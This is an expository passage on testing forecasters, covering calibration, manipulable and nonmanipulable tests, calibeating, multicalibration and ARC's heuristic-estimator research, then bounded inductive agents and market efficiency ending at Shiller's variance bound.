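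Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster that randomizes can be calibrated on any sequence of weather. This holds even if an adversary chooses each day's weather knowing the forecaster's method and whole record, as long as the adversary doesn't know the result of that day's randomization in advance.

*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), also by Foster and Hart, describes a simple method called forecast hedging. Suppose the permitted forecasts are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. It cannot have rained less often than forecast on the days given 0%, or more often than forecast on the days given 100%. So either some forecast exactly matches how often it rained on the days it was given, and the forecaster can use it, or there are two neighbouring forecasts where it rained more often than the lower one predicted and less often than the upper one predicted.

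Say it has rained on 48 of the 100 days given 40%, which is eight too many, and on 42 of the 100 days given 50%, which is eight too few. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If it rains, either the excess at 40% grows by 0.6 or the shortfall at 50% shrinks by 0.5. If it stays dry, either the excess shrinks by 0.4 or the shortfall grows by 0.5. Whatever the rainmaker does, the combined error grows by only 0.05 on average. With forecasts one percentage point apart, it would grow by only 0.005. (If the two errors differ in size, the forecaster uses a biased coin.)

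Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a different proof, dating from 1995, that explains why such a method must exist. Suppose the rainmaker had to announce a strategy first, including any use of chance. The forecaster could then work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. Rounding adds at most 5 points of error, and over enough days bad luck adds about 5 more. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game where both sides may randomize, a player who can guarantee a result by moving second can also guarantee it by moving first. A single forecasting strategy must therefore work against every rainmaker. Hart shows that 1,000 days are enough to reduce the expected average error to 10 points, and a million days to reduce it to 1 point.

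According to Hart, the paper took seven years to appear, and several journals rejected it because the result "cannot be true".

The decomposition of the Brier score also shows how little calibration guarantees about accuracy. If reliability is zero, the Brier score can be no worse than the uncertainty, because resolution is never negative. A calibrated forecaster therefore does at least as well as someone who knew the overall share of wet days in advance and forecast it every day. Calibration guarantees nothing more, so where it rains every other day, a calibrated forecaster can still score as badly as 0.25.

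### Stricter tests, same result

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that the problem extends beyond calibration to every finite test that is fair to real experts. A finite test passes or fails a forecaster based on the forecasts and outcomes for a fixed number of days. A process is a rule that gives the probability of each day's weather, given all the weather so far. A test is fair if someone who announces the true probabilities passes with a probability of, say, 95%, whatever the true process is. A charlatan who knows only the test can then also pass it with 95% probability, on every possible sequence of weather.

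The argument again reverses the order of moves. Suppose the rainmaker chooses a process by lottery, such as a coin toss between a climate with a 20% chance of rain each day and one with an 80% chance. This lottery is itself a process, with a 50% chance of rain on the first day and, if that day is wet, a 68% chance on the second. Someone who knew the lottery could announce these probabilities, and a fair test would have to pass that person 95% of the time. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker, and Ky Fan's more general minimax theorem shows that one randomized strategy works against them all.

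Keeping the test secret does not help much because, as Foster and Vohra note, the charlatan can treat a secret test as a lottery over known tests, and a lottery over fair tests is also fair.

For some tests, the cheating strategy is easy to describe. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) discusses a test that compares the average forecast with the overall share of wet days. The charlatan announces 100% whenever the average forecast so far is too low, 0% whenever it is too high, and 50% when it is exactly right. Whenever there is a gap, the next forecast shrinks it, whether or not it rains.

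*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto 2019) shows how a charlatan can pass a test that seems to measure accuracy. The test passes anyone who gave the actual sequence of weather a higher probability than a benchmark forecaster did. If each day is either wet or dry, ten days have 1,024 possible sequences. The charlatan picks one at random, gives it zero probability, and copies the benchmark's probabilities for the rest, scaling them up so that they sum to one. The charlatan then passes unless the weather follows the excluded sequence, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

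If the benchmark treats all sequences as equally likely, the charlatan beats it by giving the actual sequence a probability that is higher by less than a tenth of a percent. A tester could demand a bigger margin, but then a real expert would fail whenever the true probabilities were close to the benchmark's. The test is so easy to pass without knowledge because it must pass a real expert whatever the true probabilities are.

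### What it takes to catch a charlatan

Sandroni's theorem has several assumptions, and a tester can escape it by giving one of them up.

One way to stop forecasters from passing without knowledge is to require a complete theory before the first day, with a forecast for every possible history. Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that such forecasters cannot beat some tests of complete theories, though the proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that does not need this assumption. Roughly, these tests assign each theory a set of weather sequences. The set is certain to contain the actual sequence if the theory is true, but has no chance of containing it under almost any other theory. The theory fails if the actual sequence falls outside its set.

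Such tests require a complete theory, which for just 30 days of rain contains more than a billion forecasts, nearly all of them about histories that never happen. This requirement is unavoidable, because Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a charlatan can pass any fair test that rejects theories using only the data and predictions up to the day of rejection. To catch the charlatan, a test must be able to use a prediction such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after" against the theory before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow.

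Even an endless record cannot expose a charlatan who only has to make a forecast each day. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved that a charlatan can pass any fair test of daily forecasts in the Borel class, which covers practically any rule one could write down. Exceptions exist under the axiom of choice, but nobody could run them.

Even with complete theories, these tests hardly protect the tester in practice, because the tester may have to wait indefinitely to reject a charlatan. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) showed that for any fair test and any number of days chosen in advance, a charlatan can very probably avoid rejection for that long. If the test stops on the chosen day and passes everyone it has not yet rejected, the shortened test is finite and still fair to real experts, so the minimax argument applies. Even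 a million days of data therefore give little protection against a charlatan who planned for that many. Olszewski and Sandroni also found that, for any one probability distribution over the weather, a charlatan can make the sequences that lead to failure as improbable as desired.

A more useful way to stop charlatans from passing is to assume something about the weather. Suppose everyone knows that rain falls like the toss of a biased coin, with the same bias every day. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, point out that the tester can then require the same forecast every day and compare it with the long-run share of wet days. A charlatan would have to guess the bias before seeing any weather. The assumption has to be quite strong, though. If the tester also permits processes whose bias is itself drawn at random, charlatans can again pass any finite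 test, and only a test with an infinite record can stop them.

Pomatto gives a general condition for when such an assumption is strong enough. A test can catch charlatans in finite time if some lottery over the permitted processes produces forecasts that are far from those of every permitted process. The test uses a likelihood ratio to compare the forecaster with a hypothetical forecaster who starts from this lottery and learns from the data. For a given number of days and a given risk of failing real experts, some test of this kind is at least as hard to cheat as any other. But the test will reject a real expert if the assumption is false.

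The test in Stewart's *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009) seems to offer the best compromise. The tester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely and makes forecasts from them. An expert passes if they eventually give the actual weather a higher probability than the tester did, and if the squared differences between their forecasts and the tester's add up without limit. Under the tester's initial beliefs, a charlatan has zero probability of passing. A real expert can fail, but only if the tester's forecasts approach the true probabilities so quickly that the tester had little need of an expert. The test still requires an infinite record, and its guarantee is only as good as the tester's initial beliefs.

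The theorems above also put no limit on the charlatan's computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a test, published in 2009 by Vohra and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, that relies on real forecasters having limited computing power. It treats the outcomes as a number followed by a list of its factors, for example 8,051 followed by 83 and 97. If the factors are correct, any forecaster that did not expect them fails. Checking the factors takes one multiplication. An expert who knows the process already knows which factors will appear, but a charlatan has to find them, and no one knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to factor very large numbers.

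Sandroni's theorem guarantees that a cheating strategy still exists, but running it would take far more computation than running the test. This is reassuring in principle, but in practice the test detects forecasters without knowledge only when the outcomes contain factored numbers, which are presumably absent from real weather.

Finally, a tester can compare forecasters with one another. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) recounts a result showing that if one of two experts knows the true process, either the comparison will identify that expert or the other expert's forecasts were close to the truth. But if neither expert knows anything, both can still pass. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) finds that when experts can gather more information, a tester can also separate them by offering a contract that informed experts accept and charlatans turn down.

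### Wider classes of tests

A charlatan who has to pass enough tests may be forced to learn something. Where it rains every other day, a forecast of "50% every day" is calibrated overall, but a tester who looks separately at odd and even days will reject it. Foster and Vohra call a rule for picking out days to test a checking rule. A few checking rules can still miss a simple pattern. If two wet days alternate with two dry ones, "50% every day" passes on both odd and even days, but fails under a rule that selects days by the recent weather.

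Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence for all the checking rules that a computer program can carry out. The forecaster can pass these tests only by picking up the patterns in the data. If it rains every other day, for example, and a rule checks odd and even days separately, the forecaster has to end up giving close to 100% on wet days and close to 0% on dry ones. It starts with no knowledge and acquires some, much as a logical inductor does. The guarantee is that past forecasts will eventually fit the past data, not that tomorrow's forecast will be close to the true probability.

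Computer scientists developed a similar idea for predictions about individuals, such as the risk that a patient will fall ill. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. Let *c* be 1 for patients in a group and 0 for everyone else, let *p* be the forecast, and let *y* be 1 if the patient falls ill and 0 if not. Among patients with the same forecast, the average of

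*c* × (*y* − *p*)

must be close to zero for every group in the collection. This is also a betting condition. If a trader buys *c* shares in each patient's illness at price *p*, the expression is the trader's profit. Multicalibration means that every trader that buys by group and price roughly breaks even.

Suppose a predictor gives everyone a 50% risk, when the true risk is 80% for half the patients and 20% for the rest. The predictor is calibrated overall and has a Brier score of 0.25. If the collection includes a group of the high-risk patients, a trader can buy shares in them and gain an average of 30 cents on each. To satisfy multicalibration, the predictor must state about 80% and 20%, which lowers its Brier score to 0.16. If no group in the collection separates the two kinds of patient, the predictor can keep giving everyone 50%.

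In 2021, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related standard called outcome indistinguishability. A predictor of patient outcomes meets it if no program in a given class can reliably distinguish the patients' real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the predictor's own probabilities. When the programs are given the patient's data, the outcome and the forecast, the standard is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. It becomes stricter if they can also inspect the predictor's code.

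Neither standard guarantees true probabilities. If a secret code determines each outcome and no program in the class can break it, a forecast of 50% can pass even though every outcome is already certain. The predictor is only guaranteed to capture patterns that the chosen class of programs could detect. The usual guarantees also assume that new patients come from the same population as the data, whereas Foster and Vohra's forecaster works for any sequence of weather.

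### Gaining calibration without losing resolution

An expert could become calibrated by switching to a method like forecast hedging, but only by ignoring everything the expert knows. Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster can bring reliability down to zero while keeping its resolution. This is easy with hindsight. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, we can relabel all those forecasts as 40%. The groups stay the same, so resolution does not change, and the Brier score falls by exactly the old reliability. Foster and Hart use the term "calibeating" for improving on another forecaster's Brier score by at least this amount without hindsight.

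When the expert says 70%, for example, their method replaces the forecast with the share of wet days among the earlier days on which the expert said 70%. Where it rains every other day, this makes the forecaster that alternates between 75% and 25% perfect as soon as it has used each forecast once.

The method works on any sequence of weather because using a group's average so far, instead of its final average, adds little squared error. It adds at most 1/*n* on the group's *n*th day, and the sum of these amounts grows very slowly. With 11 possible forecasts, the corrected Brier score exceeds the score possible with hindsight by at most 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. The corrected forecasts are not always calibrated themselves, but Foster and Hart give a randomized method that achieves both calibration and the improved score. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) presents the approach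 as a way to process the output of an existing forecaster, such as a machine learning model.

Calibeating cannot supply knowledge that the original forecasts lack. If the original forecast is 50% every day, calibeating still produces forecasts near 50% and a score near 0.25. But it can combine knowledge spread across several forecasters. Suppose rain depends on whether two signals differ, and each of two forecasters sees only one signal and forecasts 49% or 51% depending on its value. Each forecaster alone is nearly useless. Foster and Hart's method for several forecasters groups the days by the pair of forecasts, which completely separates the wet days from the dry ones.

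*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that, for calibration, these guarantees do not depend on the Brier score. A forecaster that is calibrated in the usual sense also does well on the calibration part of every bounded proper score. Every decision with bounded payoffs creates such a score, so someone who acts on calibrated forecasts would have gained almost nothing by switching to a different action on all the days with a given forecast.

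A forecaster can calibeat an expert and still be a worse guide to decisions. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance of rain on five days, one of which is wet, and 80% on five others, four of which are wet. A rival gives 0% on two of the 20% days, both dry, 100% on two of the 80% days, both wet, and 50% on the remaining six, half of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the rival has the better Brier score, at 0.15 against 0.16. But someone who bets each day on whether it will rain will be wrong three times following the rival and only twice following the expert.

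The remedy, which Foster and Hart call complete calibeating, is to group the days by the pair of forecasts they received, one from each forecaster, and be calibrated within each group. In the example, the rival's six uncertain days split into three that the expert gave 20%, one of them wet, and three that the expert gave 80%, two of them wet. Forecasting 33% on the first three and 67% on the other three lowers the Brier score to 0.133 and brings the number of lost bets back down to two. Once a forecaster meets this condition, nobody making a decision can gain by also consulting the original expert.

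## Estimators that should not predict their own errors

Calibeating uses a forecaster's record to remove predictable errors. Many mathematical quantities take too much computation to calculate even once, so estimates of them have no such record. For these estimates, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) suggests a different standard: an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Most of the team worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that hopes to use such estimates to understand AI models.

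### Estimates built from arguments

A heuristic estimator is a program that receives a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, and returns an estimate of the expression's value. Nobody has yet built a satisfactory general one. Like a proof checker, a heuristic estimator doesn't look for arguments itself and only has to take proper account of those it receives. Unlike a proof, an argument may leave the answer uncertain. For example, when *N* is a billion, about one in a billion whole numbers near *e*ᴺ is prime, so a good estimate is that there are 1,000 primes between *e*ᴺ and *e*ᴺ + 1,000*N*. The true number is very probably between 500 and 2,000, but proving this might require an impossibly long search.

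The paper's main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 4.5 for each digit and 90 for all twenty. The first argument proves that 101 lies between 10.049875² and 10.049876², so the sixth decimal digit of its square root is 5. The estimate rises to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. Once all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

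| Digits proved | Their sum | Estimate for the others | Estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 5 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| 4 | 19 | 72 | 91 |
| 10 | 37 | 45 | 82 |
| 15 | 63 | 22.5 | 85.5 |
| 19 | 77 | 4.5 | 81.5 |
| 20 | 78 | 0 | 78 |

The first estimate was 12 too high through bad luck, since a sum of twenty random digits typically differs from 90 by about 13. The estimator would have been at fault only if information it had at the start indicated that later proofs would lower the total.

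### Errors the estimator cannot foresee

Christiano and colleagues first state this requirement in terms of the estimator's estimates of its own output. Write *G*(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of a quantity *Y* given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The property they call iterated estimation requires

*G*(*G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = *G*(*Y* | Π′).

Suppose the estimator has only the proof of the first digit and must estimate what its answer will be once it also has the proof of the second. It should give its current answer, 90.5. This is the martingale property, applied to new arguments instead of new observations.

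A second property, error orthogonality, requires that no estimate the program could already make would help to correct another. Let *X* be any other quantity, and let Π₁ and Π₂ both be contained in Π. Then

*G*((*Y* − *G*(*Y* | Π)) × *G*(*X* | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of *Y*, and the second is an estimate of *X* that uses no additional arguments. Suppose an estimator uses the first proof to estimate the first digit but still answers 90 for the sum. It satisfies iterated estimation for the sum because that answer never changes. But the sum tends to exceed 90 when the first digit is high, so before the proof arrives, the expected product of the error and the digit is 8.25 instead of zero. The estimator could improve its answer for the sum by adding the first digit and subtracting 4.5, which gives 90.5.

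Both properties concern only the estimator's estimates of its own answers, so a program could satisfy them by following a special rule. For example, a bad estimator might add 10 to its answer whenever it receives another argument, whatever the argument shows. It could also have a rule that when it estimates its own answer after further arguments, it ignores those arguments and returns its present answer. The program would then satisfy iterated estimation, but an observer could still predict that its answer will rise by 10 after the next argument.

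Christiano and colleagues leave open whether special instructions would still work if the estimator also had to meet other requirements, such as respect for proofs, which requires an estimate to stay within any bounds that the arguments prove. The bad estimator fails this requirement. After twenty proofs, it gives an estimate of 290 when the only possible answer is 78. A subtler program might not fail so visibly. The two properties are also hard to use as a guide to building an estimator, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code.

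### Errors that average zero

The alternative is to replace the estimator's view of its errors with their actual average. This requires a distribution of similar problems, and a predictor *X* that is easy to compute for each problem. An estimator *f* is *X*-accurate if

E[(*Y* − *f*(*Y*)) × *X*] = 0,

where E is the average over the distribution. If *X* is always 1, the condition is that the errors average zero, which is the counterpart of iterated estimation. If *X* is the estimate itself, the condition is called self-accuracy and corresponds to error orthogonality. An estimator that meets the condition for every predictor in a set is multiaccurate, a term that comes from the same research on fair prediction as multicalibration.

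This condition again means that a trader who buys *X* units of a claim worth *Y*, at the price *f*(*Y*), breaks even on average. Christiano and colleagues prove that the condition holds exactly when adding a multiple of *X* to the estimate cannot reduce its mean squared error.

Accuracy in this sense does not require closeness to the truth, which the Brier score measures. Suppose every problem has the form 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimator that ignores *a* and answers 3*b* makes errors of 2*a*. These errors average zero and are uncorrelated with its answers, so it is both 1-accurate and self-accurate, with a mean squared error of 4. An estimator that always answers zero also meets both conditions, with a mean squared error of 13. Only a test with *a* as the predictor detects the first estimator's mistake. The set of predictors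 determines how much this standard requires, as the class of traders does for unexploitability.

Linear regression produces a multiaccurate estimator for any list of predictors by finding the weighted sum of the predictors that has the smallest mean squared error. However, computing the weights can be extremely hard.

### Products of normal variables

Christiano and colleagues tried the approach on the average product of several normal variables with mean zero. By a theorem of Isserlis from 1918, this average is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs, where each pair contributes its covariance (a measure of how the two vary together). For four variables it is

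*C*₁₂*C*₃₄ + *C*₁₃*C*₂₄ + *C*₁₄*C*₂₃.

With twenty variables there are more than 650 million terms, so an estimator might add up only some of them. If the chosen terms follow a convenient pattern, a computer can add them quickly even when there are very many.

Suppose two arguments each supply a partial sum of 100 terms. If the covariances are independent random draws, the best way to combine the two sums depends on how many terms they share. The estimator should add the sums if they share no terms, and add half of each if they are identical, so as not to count anything twice. If they share 50 terms, regression adds two thirds of each.

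Counting the shared terms is the hard part. Christiano and colleagues show how to turn a logical formula into two partial sums. The first has a term for each way to set the formula's variables to true or false, and the second has a term for each way to satisfy its clauses one at a time. The shared terms correspond to the settings that make the whole formula true. Counting these settings is #P-hard, so a fast way to do it would give a fast way to count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No such method is known, so finding an accurate weighted sum of just two predictors appears intractable. The theorem doesn't rule out a more complicated combination, but the researchers conjecture that no efficient one exists.

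Approximate accuracy is easier to achieve, because a program can draw terms at random from one partial sum and check how many also belong to the other. This provably gives an approximately accurate estimator in a reasonable time, unless some of the predictors are nearly redundant. For example, the time bound becomes exponentially large if two enormous sums differ by a single term.

### The permanent of a matrix

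The second trial concerned the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. If the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 0), the permanent is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Large tables have too many choices to go through, but some quick estimates treat some of the choices as independent. One uses only the row totals, another only the column totals, and a third only the grand total. For the two-by-two table above, they give 1, 1 and 1.125.

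Regression combines the row, column and grand-total estimates of a table's permanent into an estimator that is multiaccurate over tables of random normal numbers. But this estimator gives negative estimates for some tables with no negative entries, whose permanents cannot be negative. For example, for a three-by-three table with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the row and column estimates are both zero, while the grand-total estimate is positive and has a negative weight.

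For tables without negative entries, a more natural way to combine the estimates is to multiply the row estimate by the column estimate and divide by the grand-total estimate. This gives 0.89 in the small example and can never be negative. But it is not self-accurate, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution over which its errors average zero. Requiring accuracy can therefore mean choosing an estimator that sometimes gives impossible answers over a more reasonable one.

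They conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the subjective properties, partly because it also depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution. The evidence is suggestive, not decisive, since the hardness theorem covers only exact weighted sums and the permanent is a single case. But they offer no better formal property. They also have no solution for arguments selected to mislead. If an argument computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones, it isn't clear whether the estimator should accept the inflated total or have to detect the selection.

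### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center has since adopted a more concrete standard. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an estimator of a neural network's average output should do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing. Averaging the network's outputs on *N* random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. The estimator must match this error in roughly the time *N* runs take.

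The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word the Alignment Research Center has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is zero, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, which is close to zero for large *n*. Even if the network always outputs 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can give 1 as its estimate. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that such estimators can perform terribly when their assumptions are false, but argues that some further explanation would then correct them.

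The new standard also had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The Alignment Research Center closes it by requiring good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for a short explanation to include every answer.

The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works through a network layer by layer, approximating the distribution of its internal values using their averages, covariances and higher-order corrections. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method can provably reach a small enough target error with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with 256 units per layer,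 the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The proof bounds the error averaged over random weights, so it doesn't cover trained networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any other method if it has access to the network's training history. This would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The permanent is difficult even without training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports methods that roughly match or beat sampling on several random problems, but still lag behind it on permanents of random tables of zeros and ones.

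All these results measure squared distance from the true value, so the Center now tests whether its estimators are correct rather than whether their errors are unpredictable. It remains far from its goal of explaining trained models. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the Center's executive director estimates about a 10% chance that it will achieve its most ambitious aims before AI makes human researchers' work obsolete.

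### Agents that test promises

An estimate of the reward from a choice is easier to check, because one can make the choice and see. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses this to develop a theory of decisions for agents that are not logically omniscient. An agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks one of several options, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

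A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option for each decision and predicts the reward for taking it. Its role is roughly that of a trader in logical induction, and again one must specify which hypotheses to consider, such as all rules that a computer can run within some time limit. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

The first condition is that the agent does not overestimate its rewards on average. If *e*ₜ is its estimate for decision *t* and *r*ₜ is the reward, the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ over all decisions so far must be at or below zero in the limit. This condition is weak by itself, since an agent that bets on a fair coin every time and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1 would satisfy it.

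The second condition is that the agent must have evidence for rejecting higher promises. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has to test it by following its recommendation on some occasions. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over these tests, of

*r*ₜ − *h*ₜ,

where *h*ₜ is the promised reward. On the occasions when the agent rejects the higher promise, this record must sink without limit. The agent can therefore keep rejecting a hypothesis only if the rewards in its tests keep falling short.

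Suppose the agent must choose each day between a fixed sum and a payment equal to some distant binary digit of pi. The sum alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent cannot predict the digits, half of which are 1s. One hypothesis always recommends the sum and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Tests of it pay 0.5 on average, so its record rises, and the agent can also reject it only finitely often. The same applies to hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Together, these hypotheses require the agent's estimates to approach or exceed 0.5 on days when the sum is 0.4 and to be at least 0.6 on the other days.

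These estimates average at least 0.55, and since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much. Always taking the sum or always taking the digit earns only 0.5. So the agent has to learn to take the digit when the sum is 0.4 and the sum when it is 0.6, on all but a vanishing share of days.

The theory also covers decisions whose rewards depend on a prediction of the agent. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was about to choose, and therefore that the other was better, which is a contradiction. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to choose A almost always. The prediction that A gives 0.5 is always correct, whereas a hypothesis that recommends B and predicts a reward of 1 gets 0 in every test. If the agent keeps rejecting that hypothesis,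 it must keep testing B, but so rarely that its average reward does not suffer.

### How far the agent's estimates must be true

In the pi example, the hypotheses keep the estimates from being too low and the rewards keep them from being too high, so the estimates approach the best-supported values on almost all days. Oesterheld and colleagues note that in other cases the estimates can remain too low in the limit. For example, if an option always pays 0.8 and no hypothesis in the class ever promises more than 0.5, the agent may go on estimating 0.5 forever.

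The tests also have to be representative. In the pi example, the agent cannot tell in advance which digits are 0. If it could, it could limit its tests of the hypothesis that recommends the digit to those days, and the bad record would entitle it to reject a good hypothesis. Like the logical induction criterion, the theory sets no deadline for learning.

The theory guarantees more about rewards than about beliefs. If an option always guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average, and so avoids Dutch books in the limit. When a random lottery is on offer, the agent also learns to earn at least the lottery's average payoff. But the criterion does not determine how two such agents will play a game against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone, which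 can include cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. What an agent learns to expect from the game therefore depends on which pattern they reach.

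## Market prices: hard to beat and still too volatile

The estimators and agents above are mainly theoretical, but financial markets have produced long records of real prices. The price of a stock is in effect a forecast of the money it will earn its owner. Many well-funded traders look for mistakes in these forecasts every day, and they rarely find any they can reliably profit from. Yet stock prices have swung far more than the dividends that companies went on to pay.

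### No free lunch and the right price

Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. This efficient market hypothesis combines two claims, which Richard Thaler, a founder of behavioural finance, called "no free lunch" and "the price is right" in a 2009 newspaper article that the economist Farmer recounts. "No free lunch" means that nobody can use public information to earn more than a fair return for the risk they take. "The price is right" means that the price equals the best estimate of what the asset is worth. The first claim is roughly that the market is unexploitable by traders who know only what is public, and the second is that it is correct.

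The second claim implies the first. If every price is already the best estimate, public information cannot help anyone to find a bargain. But the absence of bargains does not show that prices are right, a point that the investment firm Alpha Architect (2013) attributes to Thaler and Nicholas Barberis. Supporters of the hypothesis often point out that professional fund managers struggle to beat an index of the whole market, but this is evidence only for "no free lunch". Rubinstein (2000), a defender of rational markets, accepts the distinction in *Rational Markets*, which grew out of a debate with Thaler. He calls a market "minimally rational" if its prices are wrong but offer no abnormal profits.

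*Volatility tests and efficient markets* (Cochrane, 1991) describes an extreme case. A company will never pay its owners anything, so its stock is worth nothing. Investors require a return of 5% a year, and the stock costs $100 today, $105 on average next year, and $110.25 on average the year after. Every buyer can expect a fair return from selling to the next buyer, and nobody can expect to profit by betting against the stock. The price can stay completely wrong for as long as people expect it to keep rising.

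### Limits to arbitrage

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. In theory, it removes pricing errors. Barberis and Thaler (2003), in *A survey of behavioral finance*, use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the reasons rational traders may be unable to undo the errors of others.

In 2000, the technology company 3Com owned most of Palm, a maker of handheld computers, and each 3Com share included an implicit holding of 1.5 Palm shares. Palm closed at $95.06, so that holding alone was worth $142.59 per 3Com share, according to a calculation by Schwager (2012) quoted in the encyclopedia article *Efficient market hypothesis*. But a 3Com share cost only $81.81, which implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $60.78 per share. To profit from this, a trader would have to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares,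 selling them, and buying them back later. Rubinstein notes that obstacles to short selling can stop traders from acting even when they know a stock is overpriced.

Other errors are easy to see but risky to bet on. *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?* (Summers, 1986) gives the example of closed-end funds, which hold other companies' stocks. Anyone can add up what the holdings are worth, yet the funds often sell for less. The paper also cites Steven Schaefer's study of British government bonds, in which one bond was certain to do worse over its life than a combination of other bonds, whatever tax an investor paid. But the two investments fluctuated differently along the way, so the average difference in their returns was not statistically significant.

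*Noise* (Black, 1986) explains why well-informed traders leave errors in prices. Their information gives them an advantage but does not guarantee a profit, and bigger bets carry more risk. They also can't be sure whether the price already reflects what they know. If it does, they are trading on noise, Black's term for what people mistake for information. The errors therefore accumulate, and the price tends to drift further from the true value. Once it is far enough away, informed traders bet more and slowly push it back.

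Black suggests calling a market efficient if its price is more than half the true value and less than twice as much. A market could then price a $100 stock anywhere between $50 and $200 and still count as efficient. Black thought that at least 90% of markets met this standard at least 90% of the time, but described the factor of two as arbitrary. Later evidence supports that factor. In *Black was right*, Bouchaud, Ciliberti and colleagues report that prices tend to be wrong by roughly a factor of two and take years to return to true value.

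Summers doubts that traders who make such errors will lose their money and disappear, because markets reward risk. Irrational investors who take big risks may earn more on average than cautious rational ones and come to own more of the market. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, survey many models in which the costs of arbitrage let errors persist. The market is therefore hard to exploit for real traders, who all have limited money and patience, so large errors can remain.

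### Shiller's variance bound

We usually can't tell what a stock was worth on a given day. But if prices are often far from value, they should also move too much, which is easier to test. In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, Shiller (1981) derives a limit on how much prices can move if they are right.

Shiller starts from a model in which investors always require the same rate of return. Let *p* be today's price, and let *p*\* be the price that someone who knew all future dividends would pay. To calculate *p*\*, one adds up the dividends, reducing each by a fixed percentage for every year until it arrives. According to the model, *p* is the best forecast of *p*\* from the information available today. If *u* is the forecast's error, then

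*p*\* = *p* + *u*.

The error of a best forecast must be uncorrelated with the forecast itself. If dividends usually disappointed investors after high prices, anyone could improve the forecast by lowering it whenever it was high. (This is the condition that Christiano and colleagues call self-accuracy.) The variance of a sum of uncorrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, so

var(*p*\*) = var(*p*) + var(*u*).

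Since var(*u*) cannot be negative, var(*p*) can be at most var(*p*\*), so the price can vary no more than the value it forecasts.

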